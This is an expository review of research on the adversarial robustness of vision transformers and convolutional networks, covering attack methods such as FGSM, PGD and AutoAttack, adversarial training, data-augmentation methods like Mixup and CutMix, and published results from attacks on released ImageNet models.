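# Adversarial robustness of vision transformers and convolutional networks: the parts played by architecture and data augmentation

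## The question and the background it needs

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. In image classification, where a neural network assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, the alteration can be too small for a person to see. Until 2020, nearly all strong image classifiers were convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the picture. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the picture into square patches and relates every patch to every other. Since 2021, researchers have disagreed about which type of network resists attacks better, and whether the difference comes from the architecture or the training.

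In an early study, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) attacked publicly released networks and found that the transformers withstood small perturbations better than the CNNs. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that such comparisons were unequal. A CNN with about 25 million parameters was compared with a transformer with about 86 million, and the two were trained on different data, for different lengths of time and with different augmentation. When they matched the model sizes and adjusted the training, they could make a CNN as robust to attack as a transformer.

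Shao and colleagues defended their choice in a revised version of the paper. They argued that a single training recipe may suit one architecture and handicap another, so they preferred networks that the original designers had each tuned separately. Testing released networks helps someone choose among them, but it cannot separate the effect of the architecture from the effects of everything else that went into the training. A shared recipe can separate them only if it does not favour one architecture, so the concern is a real one.

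Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) later found, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, that small architectural changes and changes to the training scheme both affected robustness substantially, with no clear winner between the ViT and a modern CNN. A review by Mondal and Jagtap (2026), *In Transformer We Trust?*, reports that transformers often cope better with natural image corruptions but remain as vulnerable as CNNs to deliberate attacks. The original claim still circulates. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025), a medical-imaging paper, cites studies that found ViTs more resilient and attributed this to their "more structured latent spaces". Most of the evidence is experimental. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that the best-known comparisons measure differences in performance without analysing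 how the networks learn.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Write an image as a list x of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and call its correct class c. In the definition that Croce and Hein (2020) use in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, an adversarial example is a valid image z, close to x, to which the network gives the wrong class:

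$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad \|z - x\|_p \leq \varepsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^n$$

Here g_k is the network's score for class k, ε is the perturbation budget, and p specifies the norm used to measure distance. The threat model consists of the norm, the budget, and what the attacker knows about the network. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack within the threat model.

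*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why such small changes can matter. Suppose the sum has n inputs and the weights have average size m. An attacker who raises each input by ε where its weight is positive, and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative, increases the sum by ε·m·n. This increase grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only ε. A colour image at 224 × 224, the usual resolution for the ImageNet benchmark (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), has 150,528 input values. Random noise of the same size changes the sum much less, because its direction at each input is unrelated to the weight and most of its effect cancels.

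Three norms recur in this literature. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one value, the ℓ2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes. Singh and colleagues evaluate ImageNet networks at limits of 4/255, 2 and 75 respectively. These limits allow very different changes, so robustness in one norm does not guarantee robustness in another. The ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker change all 150,528 values by 4/255 at once, which gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1 and an ℓ1 distance of about 2,360, both far above the other two limits. The ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change only four values but move each from one end of its range to the other, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

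An 8-bit image stores each value at one of 256 levels, so one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of that. As Goodfellow and colleagues noted, 8-bit storage discards anything finer than 1/255, so a perturbation this small exists only in the decimal numbers that enter the network, and saving the attacked image as an 8-bit file would round it away. The standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, about 0.0157, is roughly sixteen times as large as 0.001.

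Much of the early evidence for transformers comes from the small end of this scale. Shao and colleagues used budgets from 0.001 to 0.01, and at 0.01 almost every network had robust accuracy at or near zero. At 4/255, Bai and colleagues found 0.0% robust accuracy for both their CNN and their transformer after ordinary training (without adversarial examples). Ordinarily trained networks therefore can't be ranked at the standard budget, and comparing them requires much smaller perturbations.

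### How the attacks work

An attacker with full access to a network, in what researchers call the white-box setting, can compute how the network's loss L (its measure of error) changes with each pixel. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

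where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. It needs one gradient computation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its purpose was speed and that it was never meant to find the best adversarial example.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, with the update

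$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and 𝒮 the set of allowed perturbations. The projection Π brings the result back inside the budget; for ℓ∞ this means clipping each value to within ε of the original. The number in a name such as PGD-40 is the number of steps. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

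Croce and Hein showed that PGD, as commonly run, can fail badly. Two weaknesses are its fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others, and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network puts a probability very near 1 on the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero and may round to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its decisions. On one published network for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, the gradient had vanished for almost every pixel, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work again.

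Their remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run together without tuning:

- APGD with cross-entropy, a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which does not change when someone rescales the scores;
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation able to change the decision;
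- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and simply queries the network, up to 5,000 times per image.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran these attacks on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 networks. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. The RobustBench leaderboard has since adopted AutoAttack, and by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) the leaderboard listed more than 120 defences with their AutoAttack accuracy.

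### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. The gap is widest under gradient masking, where adversarial examples lie close by but the network lacks gradients that would help an attacker find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on some form of gradient masking. The causes included operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and very deep computations in which the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks designed to overcome each obstacle broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

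They also listed five signs that something is wrong: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks (which lack access to the network's internals) beat white-box ones, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, an unlimited perturbation budget does not bring accuracy to zero, or a larger budget does not help the attacker. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that these signs do not cover every case and that their absence cannot prove that gradients are sound, although many authors have since treated it as proof.

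The choice of attack can reverse a ranking of architectures. At ε = 0.001, Shao and colleagues found that the transformer Swin-S kept 40.0% robust accuracy under PGD-40, compared with 35.4% for the convolutional SEResNet50. Under AutoAttack, Swin-S fell to 7.9% and SEResNet50 to 21.6%, so the PGD figures alone would have given the wrong order. Results from FGSM or a short PGD run therefore deserve less weight in this dispute than results from AutoAttack.

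### Adversarial training and its price

The most dependable defence so far is to train on adversarial examples made against the network as it learns. Mądry and colleagues stated the aim as a min-max problem, which for a training set of N images reads:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation δ_i that gives the highest loss on each training image x_i. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to minimise the average of these worst-case losses over the N images. In practice, a few PGD steps approximate the inner problem, and the ordinary training update then runs on the perturbed image.

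Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Bai and colleagues found that clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.9% to 66.8% for a ResNet-50 and from 76.8% to 66.5% for a transformer of similar size, both with a perturbation budget of 4/255 during training. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), raising the share of adversarial examples in the training mix tended to increase robustness and worsen results on clean images.

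Adversarial training also takes more compute than ordinary training. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, in addition to the pass that updates the weights, so training with two-step attacks takes about three times as long as ordinary training for the same number of epochs, or runs through the training set. Singh and colleagues counted 150 passes per image for 50 epochs with two attack steps, and 1,200 for 300 epochs with three. For one small network, this eightfold increase raised robust accuracy from 47.5% to 50.2%. Their count excludes the ordinary training that produced the starting weights.

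Robust accuracies from ordinary and adversarial training can't be compared directly, and even specialists confuse them. Shao and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 59.8% at a perturbation budget of 0.001 for a transformer trained without adversarial examples. Mondal and Jagtap, for example, mistakenly attribute that figure to adversarial training.

### The networks and their parts

Six network families recur in the comparisons. They differ in how they move information across the image and in several less obvious parts.

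ResNet is the classic CNN. In its convolutional layers, each output value depends on a small neighbourhood of the input, usually 3 × 3, and the same filter applies everywhere. The ViT uses self-attention, which turns each patch's features into a weighted average over all patches. The network computes the weights from the patches' content. DeiT is a ViT with a training recipe suited to less data. Its paper, *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), describes DeiT-B as identical to ViT-B apart from the training. Many authors therefore use the two names interchangeably.

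Swin limits attention to small windows and shifts the windows between layers so information can cross their borders. ConvNeXt is a CNN redesigned to resemble Swin, with large depthwise convolutions (filters that treat each feature channel separately) in place of attention. XCiT (2021) computes attention between feature channels instead of between patches, and adds depthwise convolutions so neighbouring patches can interact.

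| Network | What mixes information across the image | Layout | Stem | Activation | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | small convolutions | hierarchical | one 7 × 7 convolution, then pooling | ReLU | BatchNorm |
| ConvNeXt | 7 × 7 depthwise convolutions | hierarchical | 4 × 4 patches | GELU | LayerNorm |
| ViT, DeiT | self-attention over all patches | isotropic | usually 16 × 16 patches | GELU | LayerNorm |
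| Swin | self-attention within shifted windows | hierarchical | 4 × 4 patches | GELU | LayerNorm |
| XCiT | attention over channels, plus depthwise convolutions | isotropic | several small convolutions | GELU | mainly LayerNorm |

A hierarchical network lowers its spatial resolution in stages, while an isotropic one keeps a single resolution after the stem, the first layers that turn pixels into features. A patch stem cuts the image into non-overlapping squares in one layer, and a convolutional stem shrinks it step by step with overlapping filters. The activation function is the non-linear step between layers. ReLU sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner at zero, whereas GELU is a smooth curve of similar shape. BatchNorm rescales features using statistics from a whole batch of training images, and LayerNorm uses only the features of each image. Letters after a model's name give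 its size, which is T (tiny), S (small), B (base) or L (large), and "/16" gives the patch width in pixels.

The table shows several differences between a ResNet and a ViT that might make them behave differently under attack, and attention is only one of them. ConvNeXt has no attention but shares most of Swin's other parts. XCiT has both attention and convolutions.

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of training recipe and architecture on clean accuracy. They modified a ResNet-50 step by step until it resembled a Swin transformer without attention. Adopting the transformer training recipe, with 300 epochs instead of 90, a different optimiser, heavy augmentation and more regularisation, raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Redistributing the layers among the stages raised it to 79.4%, a patch stem to 79.5%, and depthwise convolutions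 in a wider network to 80.5%. Rearranging the block and enlarging the filters to 7 × 7 added 0.1 points, and replacing ReLU with GELU changed nothing. Keeping only one activation per block then raised accuracy to 81.3%, practically the level of Swin-T, and removing two normalisation layers raised it to 81.4%. The training recipe accounts for 2.7 of the 5.3 points gained across these steps, about half.

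A component's effect on clean accuracy is a poor guide to its effect on robustness. In that sequence, the patch stem added a tenth of a point to clean accuracy and GELU added nothing, but in adversarial training Bai and colleagues found that the activation function had a large effect on robustness, and Singh and colleagues found the same for the stem.

### Data augmentation, and two kinds of robustness

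Data augmentation changes the training images at random so that the network meets more variety than the data set contains. Basic methods crop and flip images, while heavier ones distort an image or blend two of them. Transformers usually get more augmentation because they have fewer built-in assumptions about images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues explain that a CNN treats nearby pixels as related and handles a pattern the same way wherever it occurs, while a ViT has to learn most spatial relations from examples and generalises poorly when it has too few. A comparison of a standard ViT with a standard ResNet is therefore nearly always also a comparison of heavy with basic augmentation.

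Data augmentation is more obviously connected to corruption robustness than to adversarial robustness. Corruption robustness is accuracy under noise, blur, fog and similar changes that no attacker has chosen. ImageNet-C, the usual test, applies 75 such corruptions. Researchers have often designed augmentation methods to improve this kind of robustness, and a network trained on distorted images can reasonably be expected to cope better with other distortions. An adversarial attack is a search for the worst change within the perturbation budget, and training on random changes does not necessarily prepare a network for it.

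In an early control experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with training on random noise. Without any defence, their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at a budget of 0.25. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% when every pixel moved by the full amount, and at 90.4% when the amount varied.

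## What mixing and corrupting training images does to one convolutional network

In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment on digits, training with random noise gave almost no protection against FGSM. That result may not carry over to modern augmentation, which changes training images much more than the noise did and sometimes changes the labels too. To test whether it does, researchers train one network, usually a ResNet, several times without adversarial examples and change only the augmentation between runs. Because the architecture stays the same, a large difference in robust accuracy has to come from the augmentation.

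### Methods that mix two images

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a finite list of examples, so it constrains the network only at those points. *mixup* (2017) introduced a way to fill the gaps with blends. Mixup takes two training images x_A and x_B with labels y_A and y_B, picks a number λ between 0 and 1, and trains on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_A + (1-\lambda)\, x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)\, y_B$$

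Each original label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. If λ is 0.7, Mixup overlays a dog image and a cat image with 70% of the weight on the dog, and the label becomes 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat. Mixup draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. As α approaches zero, almost every λ falls near 0 or 1, so Mixup becomes nearly the same as ordinary training.

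Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, kept the label rule but pasted a rectangle of one image into the other:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B$$

The mask M is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. For an image of width W and height H, the rectangle measures W√(1−λ) by H√(1−λ), so it covers a fraction 1−λ of the area. If a picture of a dog is 224 × 224 pixels and λ = 0.75, the rectangle is 112 × 112 pixels, or one quarter of the picture. Pixels from a cat picture fill the rectangle, and the label becomes 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat.

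Much of CutMix's benefit on clean images comes from the proportional label. On CIFAR-100 (32 × 32 images in 100 classes), CutMix lowered the clean error of a large CNN from 16.45% to 14.47%, but the error was 15.89% when Yun and colleagues gave each mixed image only the label of its larger part.

CutMix chooses its rectangle at random, so a box that adds "0.25 cat" to the label may contain no part of the cat. *SaliencyMix* (Uddin, Monira and colleagues, 2020) uses a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture most likely to draw a viewer's eye. It cuts the box around the most salient pixel and still sets the label by area. *SUMix* (Qin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) leaves the mixed images unchanged and corrects the labels. It compares the network's output for the mixed image with its outputs for the two originals, then shifts λ towards the original that the mixture resembles more. It also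 adds a loss term that allows for uncertainty in the mixture.

Puzzle Mix is the most elaborate of these methods. Kim, Choo and Song (2020), in *Puzzle Mix*, define the mixed image as

$$h(x_0, x_1) = (1-z) \odot \Pi_0^{\top} x_0 + z \odot \Pi_1^{\top} x_1, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i$$

with the label (1−λ)y₀ + λy₁. Here z is a mask over n blocks of the image, and Π₀ and Π₁ are rearrangements that move blocks to new positions. The algorithm first measures saliency as the size of the loss gradient at each location, averaged over a grid of between 2 × 2 and 16 × 16 blocks. It then chooses z for every block: 0 shows the first image, 1 shows the second, and ½ shows an even blend. A good mask keeps salient parts visible, avoids ragged borders and visible seams, and mixes the images in roughly the proportion drawn at random beforehand.

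With the mask fixed, the algorithm moves salient blocks out of the areas the mask hides, with a penalty that grows with the distance moved. On CIFAR-100, Puzzle Mix had a clean error of 15.95%, compared with 16.38% without the rearrangement and 17.39% without the half-and-half blocks. The saliency calculation requires an extra forward and backward pass for each batch. It also produces the gradient that an FGSM attack needs, so Kim and colleagues could add adversarial examples to the training without any further passes. They reported this variant separately, and it matters a great deal for the results below.

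### Methods that distort one image

The remaining methods work on a single image and keep its label. RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations, such as rotation or a change of contrast, with one setting that controls the strength of all of them.

A long chain of such operations can ruin an image. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, therefore blended several short chains:

1. Build three chains, each with one to three random operations, and apply each chain to the original image.
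2. Average the three results with random weights that sum to 1.
3. Blend that average with the original image, again with a random weight.
4. Repeat the process to get a second version of the same image.

The network learns the usual label from the original image, and a second loss term penalises it when its predictions for the three versions disagree:

$$L(p_{orig}, y) + w \cdot \mathrm{JS}(p_{orig};\, p_{aug1};\, p_{aug2})$$

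Here w is a fixed weight, and each p is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to one version. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, measures how far each of the three lists lies from their average. It is zero when the three lists are identical.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced DeepAugment, which distorts training images in ways nobody would specify by hand. It takes a network that turns images into images, such as one that sharpens or compresses pictures, and damages its weights. It then passes each training image through the damaged network. From time to time, it damages the weights in a new random way.

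AugMix and DeepAugment both aim to improve corruption robustness, and do so substantially. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this on ImageNet-C with the mean corruption error, a scale on which an older network, AlexNet, scores 100. AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's score from 80.6 to 68.4 and slightly reduced its error on clean images. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports 60.4 for DeepAugment and 53.6 for the two methods together, which is more than 23 points below that paper's baseline.

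An ablation on corrupted CIFAR-10 images shows how each part of AugMix affects error. A WideResNet (a ResNet with many more channels per layer) started with an error of 26.9%. Using one random chain per image lowered it to 17.0%, blending several chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 11.2%. Adding Mixup as well raised the error to 13.3%, so the benefits of these methods do not simply add up.

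Hendrycks and colleagues did not claim that AugMix resists attacks, but their experiments show that robustness to corruption has little in common with robustness to attacks. Averaged over four CNNs, AugMix cut the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 29.0% with ordinary training to 12.5%. Adversarial training cut it only to 27.2% and raised the error on clean images from 5.4% to 17.3%. CutMix did not help with these corruptions, giving an error of 30.3%.

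### What happens under a one-step attack

Kim and colleagues claimed adversarial robustness for Puzzle Mix, Yun and colleagues for CutMix, and Uddin and colleagues for SaliencyMix. Their main evidence is accuracy under the FGSM attack. In the table below, the ImageNet column comes from Yun and colleagues and the other three from Kim and colleagues, whose error rates are converted here to robust accuracy. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes and 64 × 64 images. WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and ten times the usual width, and PreActResNet-18 is a small ResNet that reorders the layers inside each block.

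| Augmentation | ResNet-50, ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | PreActResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 8.2% | 36.1% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| Mixup | 24.4% | 43.4% | 29.9% | 11.3% |
| CutMix | 31.0% | 20.7% | 13.6% | 12.8% |
| AugMix | – | 44.4% | 23.0% | 10.0% |
| Puzzle Mix | – | 36.3% | 20.5% | 7.5% |
| Puzzle Mix plus adversarial examples | – | 52.8% | 42.9% | 17.9% |

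Yun and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget for their ImageNet figures, but Kim and colleagues say their own budget of 8/255 follows the same protocol. Uddin and colleagues report identical ImageNet figures and add 32.96% for SaliencyMix, so their table extends the earlier experiment by one entry and does not replicate it. None of these figures has an error bar, so SaliencyMix's two-point lead over CutMix means little.

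In the ImageNet column, augmentation appears to improve robustness greatly. All the networks are ResNet-50s trained for 300 epochs without adversarial examples, and their clean accuracies lie between 76.3% and 78.6%. Under FGSM, CutMix nearly quadruples the baseline's accuracy. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image and leaves the label unchanged, reaches only 11.5%, so removing part of the image is not enough to produce the effect.

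The CIFAR-100 columns are harder to reconcile with that success. Under the same attack and budget, CutMix lowers the WideResNet's robust accuracy by 15 points but raises the PreActResNet's by 2.5. Mixup is the only mixing method that helps in every column, by 3 to 19 points. Without mixing, the two networks differ by 25 points, more than the effect of any augmentation without adversarial examples on either network. The WideResNet trained for 400 epochs and the PreActResNet for 1,200, so the gap cannot be attributed to architecture alone.

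Clean accuracy does not explain which methods do well under attack. Puzzle Mix had the lowest clean error of the methods without adversarial examples in all three of Kim and colleagues' comparisons. On the WideResNet, it reduced corruption error from 49.1% to 42.5% but performed only about as well as the baseline under FGSM. On Tiny-ImageNet, it did slightly worse than the baseline under FGSM.

The large gains for Puzzle Mix all come from the variant with adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100, that variant perturbs each image with probability 0.1 and a budget of 10/255. In a separate series on Tiny-ImageNet, Kim and colleagues raised this probability from 0 to 0.3. The FGSM error fell from 92.7% to 79.8%, while the clean error rose from 37.6% to 40.5%. This trade-off is usual for small-scale adversarial training, so there is little reason to attribute the gains to mixing.

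*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) proposes more generally that augmentation makes a network more robust when some of the altered images stay close to the originals. The study compared five augmentation methods, including AugMix, RandAugment and DeepAugment, with plain training, and tested robustness to corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of visual domain. Every method that produced some nearby images improved overall robustness, but StyleAug, which repaints images in another style and produced none, did not.

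The rule fits AugMix well, because AugMix always blends the original image back in. CutMix fits it less well. It sometimes pastes a box of only a few pixels, which leaves the image almost unchanged, yet the WideResNet still lost 15 points with it. Overall robustness also combines corruptions with attacks, and Puzzle Mix shows that robustness to one can improve without robustness to the other.

### Why one paper reports 23% and another 91%

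Published FGSM errors for CutMix on CIFAR-100 differ so much, even between small 18-layer ResNets, that they are very unlikely to measure the same thing. *DiffuseMix* (Islam, Zaheer and colleagues, 2024) reports 23.20% for a PreActResNet-18, while Qin and colleagues report 91.15% for a ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255.

Adversarial training would be an obvious explanation. Islam and colleagues say that they adapted a fast adversarial-training method to create their attacked images, and a reader could take this to mean that the networks had trained on such images. A comparison with Kim and colleagues' results for the same type of network points to a simpler cause:

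| Augmentation | "FGSM error" in Islam and colleagues | Clean error in Kim and colleagues | FGSM error in Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 23.67% | 23.67% | 88.89% |
| Mixup | 23.16% | 23.16% | 70.09% |
| CutMix | 23.20% | 23.20% | 86.38% |
| Puzzle Mix | 19.62% | 19.62% | 79.47% |

The first two columns match to the last digit, as they do for these four methods on Tiny-ImageNet. Islam and colleagues' table gives CutMix a clean accuracy of 76.80%, so its clean error is 23.20%. They most likely copied the wrong column, which would make the 23% an error rate on unmodified images.

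Their new method, DiffuseMix, joins part of a photograph to a version restyled by an image generator and blends in a fractal pattern. Its supposed FGSM error on CIFAR-100 is 17.38%, below its clean error of 17.50%, which would mean that the network classifies attacked images slightly better than clean ones. The paper's supplement lists errors on adversarial CIFAR-100 inputs of 97.0% for CutMix and 90.2% for DiffuseMix. Islam and colleagues took the comparison figures from earlier work and do not name the attack or its budget beside them, but errors of this size are much more believable for ordinary training.

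Without the mistaken figure, the disagreement is between 86.4% and 91.2%. Neither network was trained on adversarial examples, and ordinary differences in set-up could explain the gap. Kim and colleagues trained for 1,200 epochs and drew λ uniformly, while Qin and colleagues trained for 800 epochs with α = 0.2, which makes most mixtures resemble one of the two original images.

Qin and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the idea that better labels bring robustness. Correcting the labels improved clean accuracy for all four mixing methods they attacked. But while FGSM error fell by 0.7 points for CutMix and 0.1 for another method, it rose by 1.9 for SaliencyMix and 1.0 for the fourth. All eight networks, with and without the correction, misclassified about nine in ten attacked images. The test included no network trained without mixing, so the results don't show whether mixing itself helped.

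### Why one-step attacks can flatter mixing

FGSM's single step works well when the loss rises along its whole length. If the loss rises for the first 2/255 and then falls, an FGSM step of 8/255 goes past the peak and may land on an image that the network classifies correctly, even though it misclassifies one closer to the original. PGD with steps of 2/255 is much more likely to find that closer image.

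Mixup gives some reason to expect this kind of failure, because it trains the network along straight lines between pairs of images. If two images differ by 0.3 at a typical pixel, a blend with λ = 0.9 changes that pixel by 0.03, about the same as an attack budget of 8/255. But the blend moves the image towards another photograph, while an attacker can choose any direction, including many that no blend covers. Mixup may curve the loss around a clean image enough to mislead a single gradient step without removing nearby images that the network misclassifies. This mechanism is plausible, but the FGSM tables alone cannot confirm it.

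Kim and colleagues' results show how misleading FGSM can be. Their WideResNet trained with Puzzle Mix and adversarial examples kept 52.8% robust accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, but 9.8% under PGD with seven steps of 2/255. In another version, they always added the adversarial perturbation at full strength instead of shrinking it by a random factor. FGSM accuracy rose to 56.8% but PGD accuracy fell to 8.8%, so tuning the method with FGSM would have favored the network that was less robust to PGD.

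These networks were trained on one-step adversarial examples, which may have made them especially good at resisting one-step attacks. The drop may therefore be a different size for plain Mixup or CutMix. Kim and colleagues also ran PGD at 4/255 against PreActResNet-18 networks trained with several mixing methods, and Puzzle Mix did best. But they used the Puzzle Mix variant that trains on adversarial examples and compared it with methods that don't, so the result cannot show that its way of mixing is better.

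The 31.0% accuracy for CutMix on ImageNet deserves similar caution. Ordinarily trained networks had zero accuracy at 4/255 in Bai and colleagues' tests, so a ResNet-50 that really kept 31% at 8/255 would be a remarkable exception, and a single FGSM step is too weak an attack to establish one. The result is good evidence that mixing changes how a network responds to its own gradient, but it does little to show that adversarial examples have become rarer.

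### Many versions of one ResNet-50

Most of these experiments compare a handful of training methods chosen by researchers promoting a new one. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, assembled a broader set of 48 ResNet-50s with identical architectures, trained on ImageNet in different ways. They excluded even networks with a different activation function, because such small changes can drastically affect performance.

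The set covers seven broad categories of training. One uses Stylized ImageNet, which gives every photograph the texture of a painting so that texture no longer indicates the class. Another consists of adversarially trained networks with a range of budgets. Gavrikov and Keuper built the set to test whether known biases, such as a preference for texture over shape, explain how well a network generalises. The set is also a useful control for the dispute over transformers, because any difference between two of its networks must come from training or chance.

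The collection is broad, but two networks in it may differ in training schedule and length as well as in augmentation, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of one method as Yun and colleagues' matched runs do. Studying augmentation with this collection also requires separating the adversarially trained networks from the rest, because their much greater robustness would otherwise obscure the other differences.

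### Why the results do not carry over to transformers

Changing only the augmentation can shift a ResNet-50's FGSM accuracy by more than 20 points. Comparing a network trained with Mixup and CutMix to one trained with only crops and flips is therefore unreliable, at least under a weak attack. These results do not show that heavy augmentation explains the apparent robustness of transformers, because CutMix had opposite effects on two ResNets attacked in the same way, and a ViT differs from either ResNet far more than they differ from each other.

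Qin and colleagues came close to testing directly whether mixing affects a transformer as it affects a CNN. They trained DeiT-S and Swin-T on CIFAR-100 with CutMix and three other mixing methods, but reported only clean accuracy for these two and ran their FGSM attack only on the ResNet-18. A direct test would require training a transformer and a CNN, each with and without mixing, and attacking all four networks with the same strong attack. Most released transformers can't be used for this, because their designers trained them with heavy augmentation and published no version without it.

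## Attacks on released models

The easiest way to compare transformers with CNNs is to attack networks that other people have trained. Studies that do this cover many architectures at once, and they are the source of the claim that transformers are intrinsically more robust.

### The main white-box results

Shao and colleagues took all their networks from public model libraries. They measured clean accuracy on the full ImageNet test set and robust accuracy on 1,000 test images, using PGD-40 and AutoAttack at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.01. The table gives some of their results. "Extra data" is the number of images used to train a network before its training on ImageNet.

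| Network | Type | Extra data | Clean accuracy | PGD-40, ε = 0.001 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.001 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 with SAM | transformer | none | 76.7% | 63.4% | 59.8% | 26.0% |
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 14 million | 77.6% | 55.4% | 48.1% | 6.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 14 million | 79.2% | 55.1% | 46.6% | 8.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 14 million | 75.7% | 48.9% | 39.8% | 5.4% |
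| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | neither | none | 73.8% | 41.9% | 34.5% | 3.8% |
| DeiT-S/16 | transformer | none | 77.7% | 48.9% | 30.2% | 1.2% |
| ViT-B/16-Res | hybrid | 14 million | 84.0% | 45.5% | 27.7% | 0.9% |
| SEResNet50 | CNN with channel attention | none | 75.7% | 35.4% | 21.6% | 0.6% |
| DeiT-B/16 | transformer | none | 81.3% | 46.6% | 20.4% | 0.3% |
| VGG16 | CNN | none | 71.6% | 26.3% | 16.7% | 0.5% |
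| ConvNeXt-S | CNN | none | 82.7% | 42.4% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | CNN | none | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | hybrid | none | 80.1% | 37.1% | 12.9% | 0.1% |
| ResNet50-swsl | CNN | 940 million | 81.2% | 24.7% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Swin-S | transformer | none | 81.8% | 40.0% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

At 0.001, the plain ViTs are far ahead of every CNN. At 0.01, AutoAttack reduced every network's accuracy to below 1%. A sample of 1,000 images gives a margin of error of two or three percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the 32-point gap between ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-S. But each row comes from a single training run, and nobody knows how much a second run would differ.

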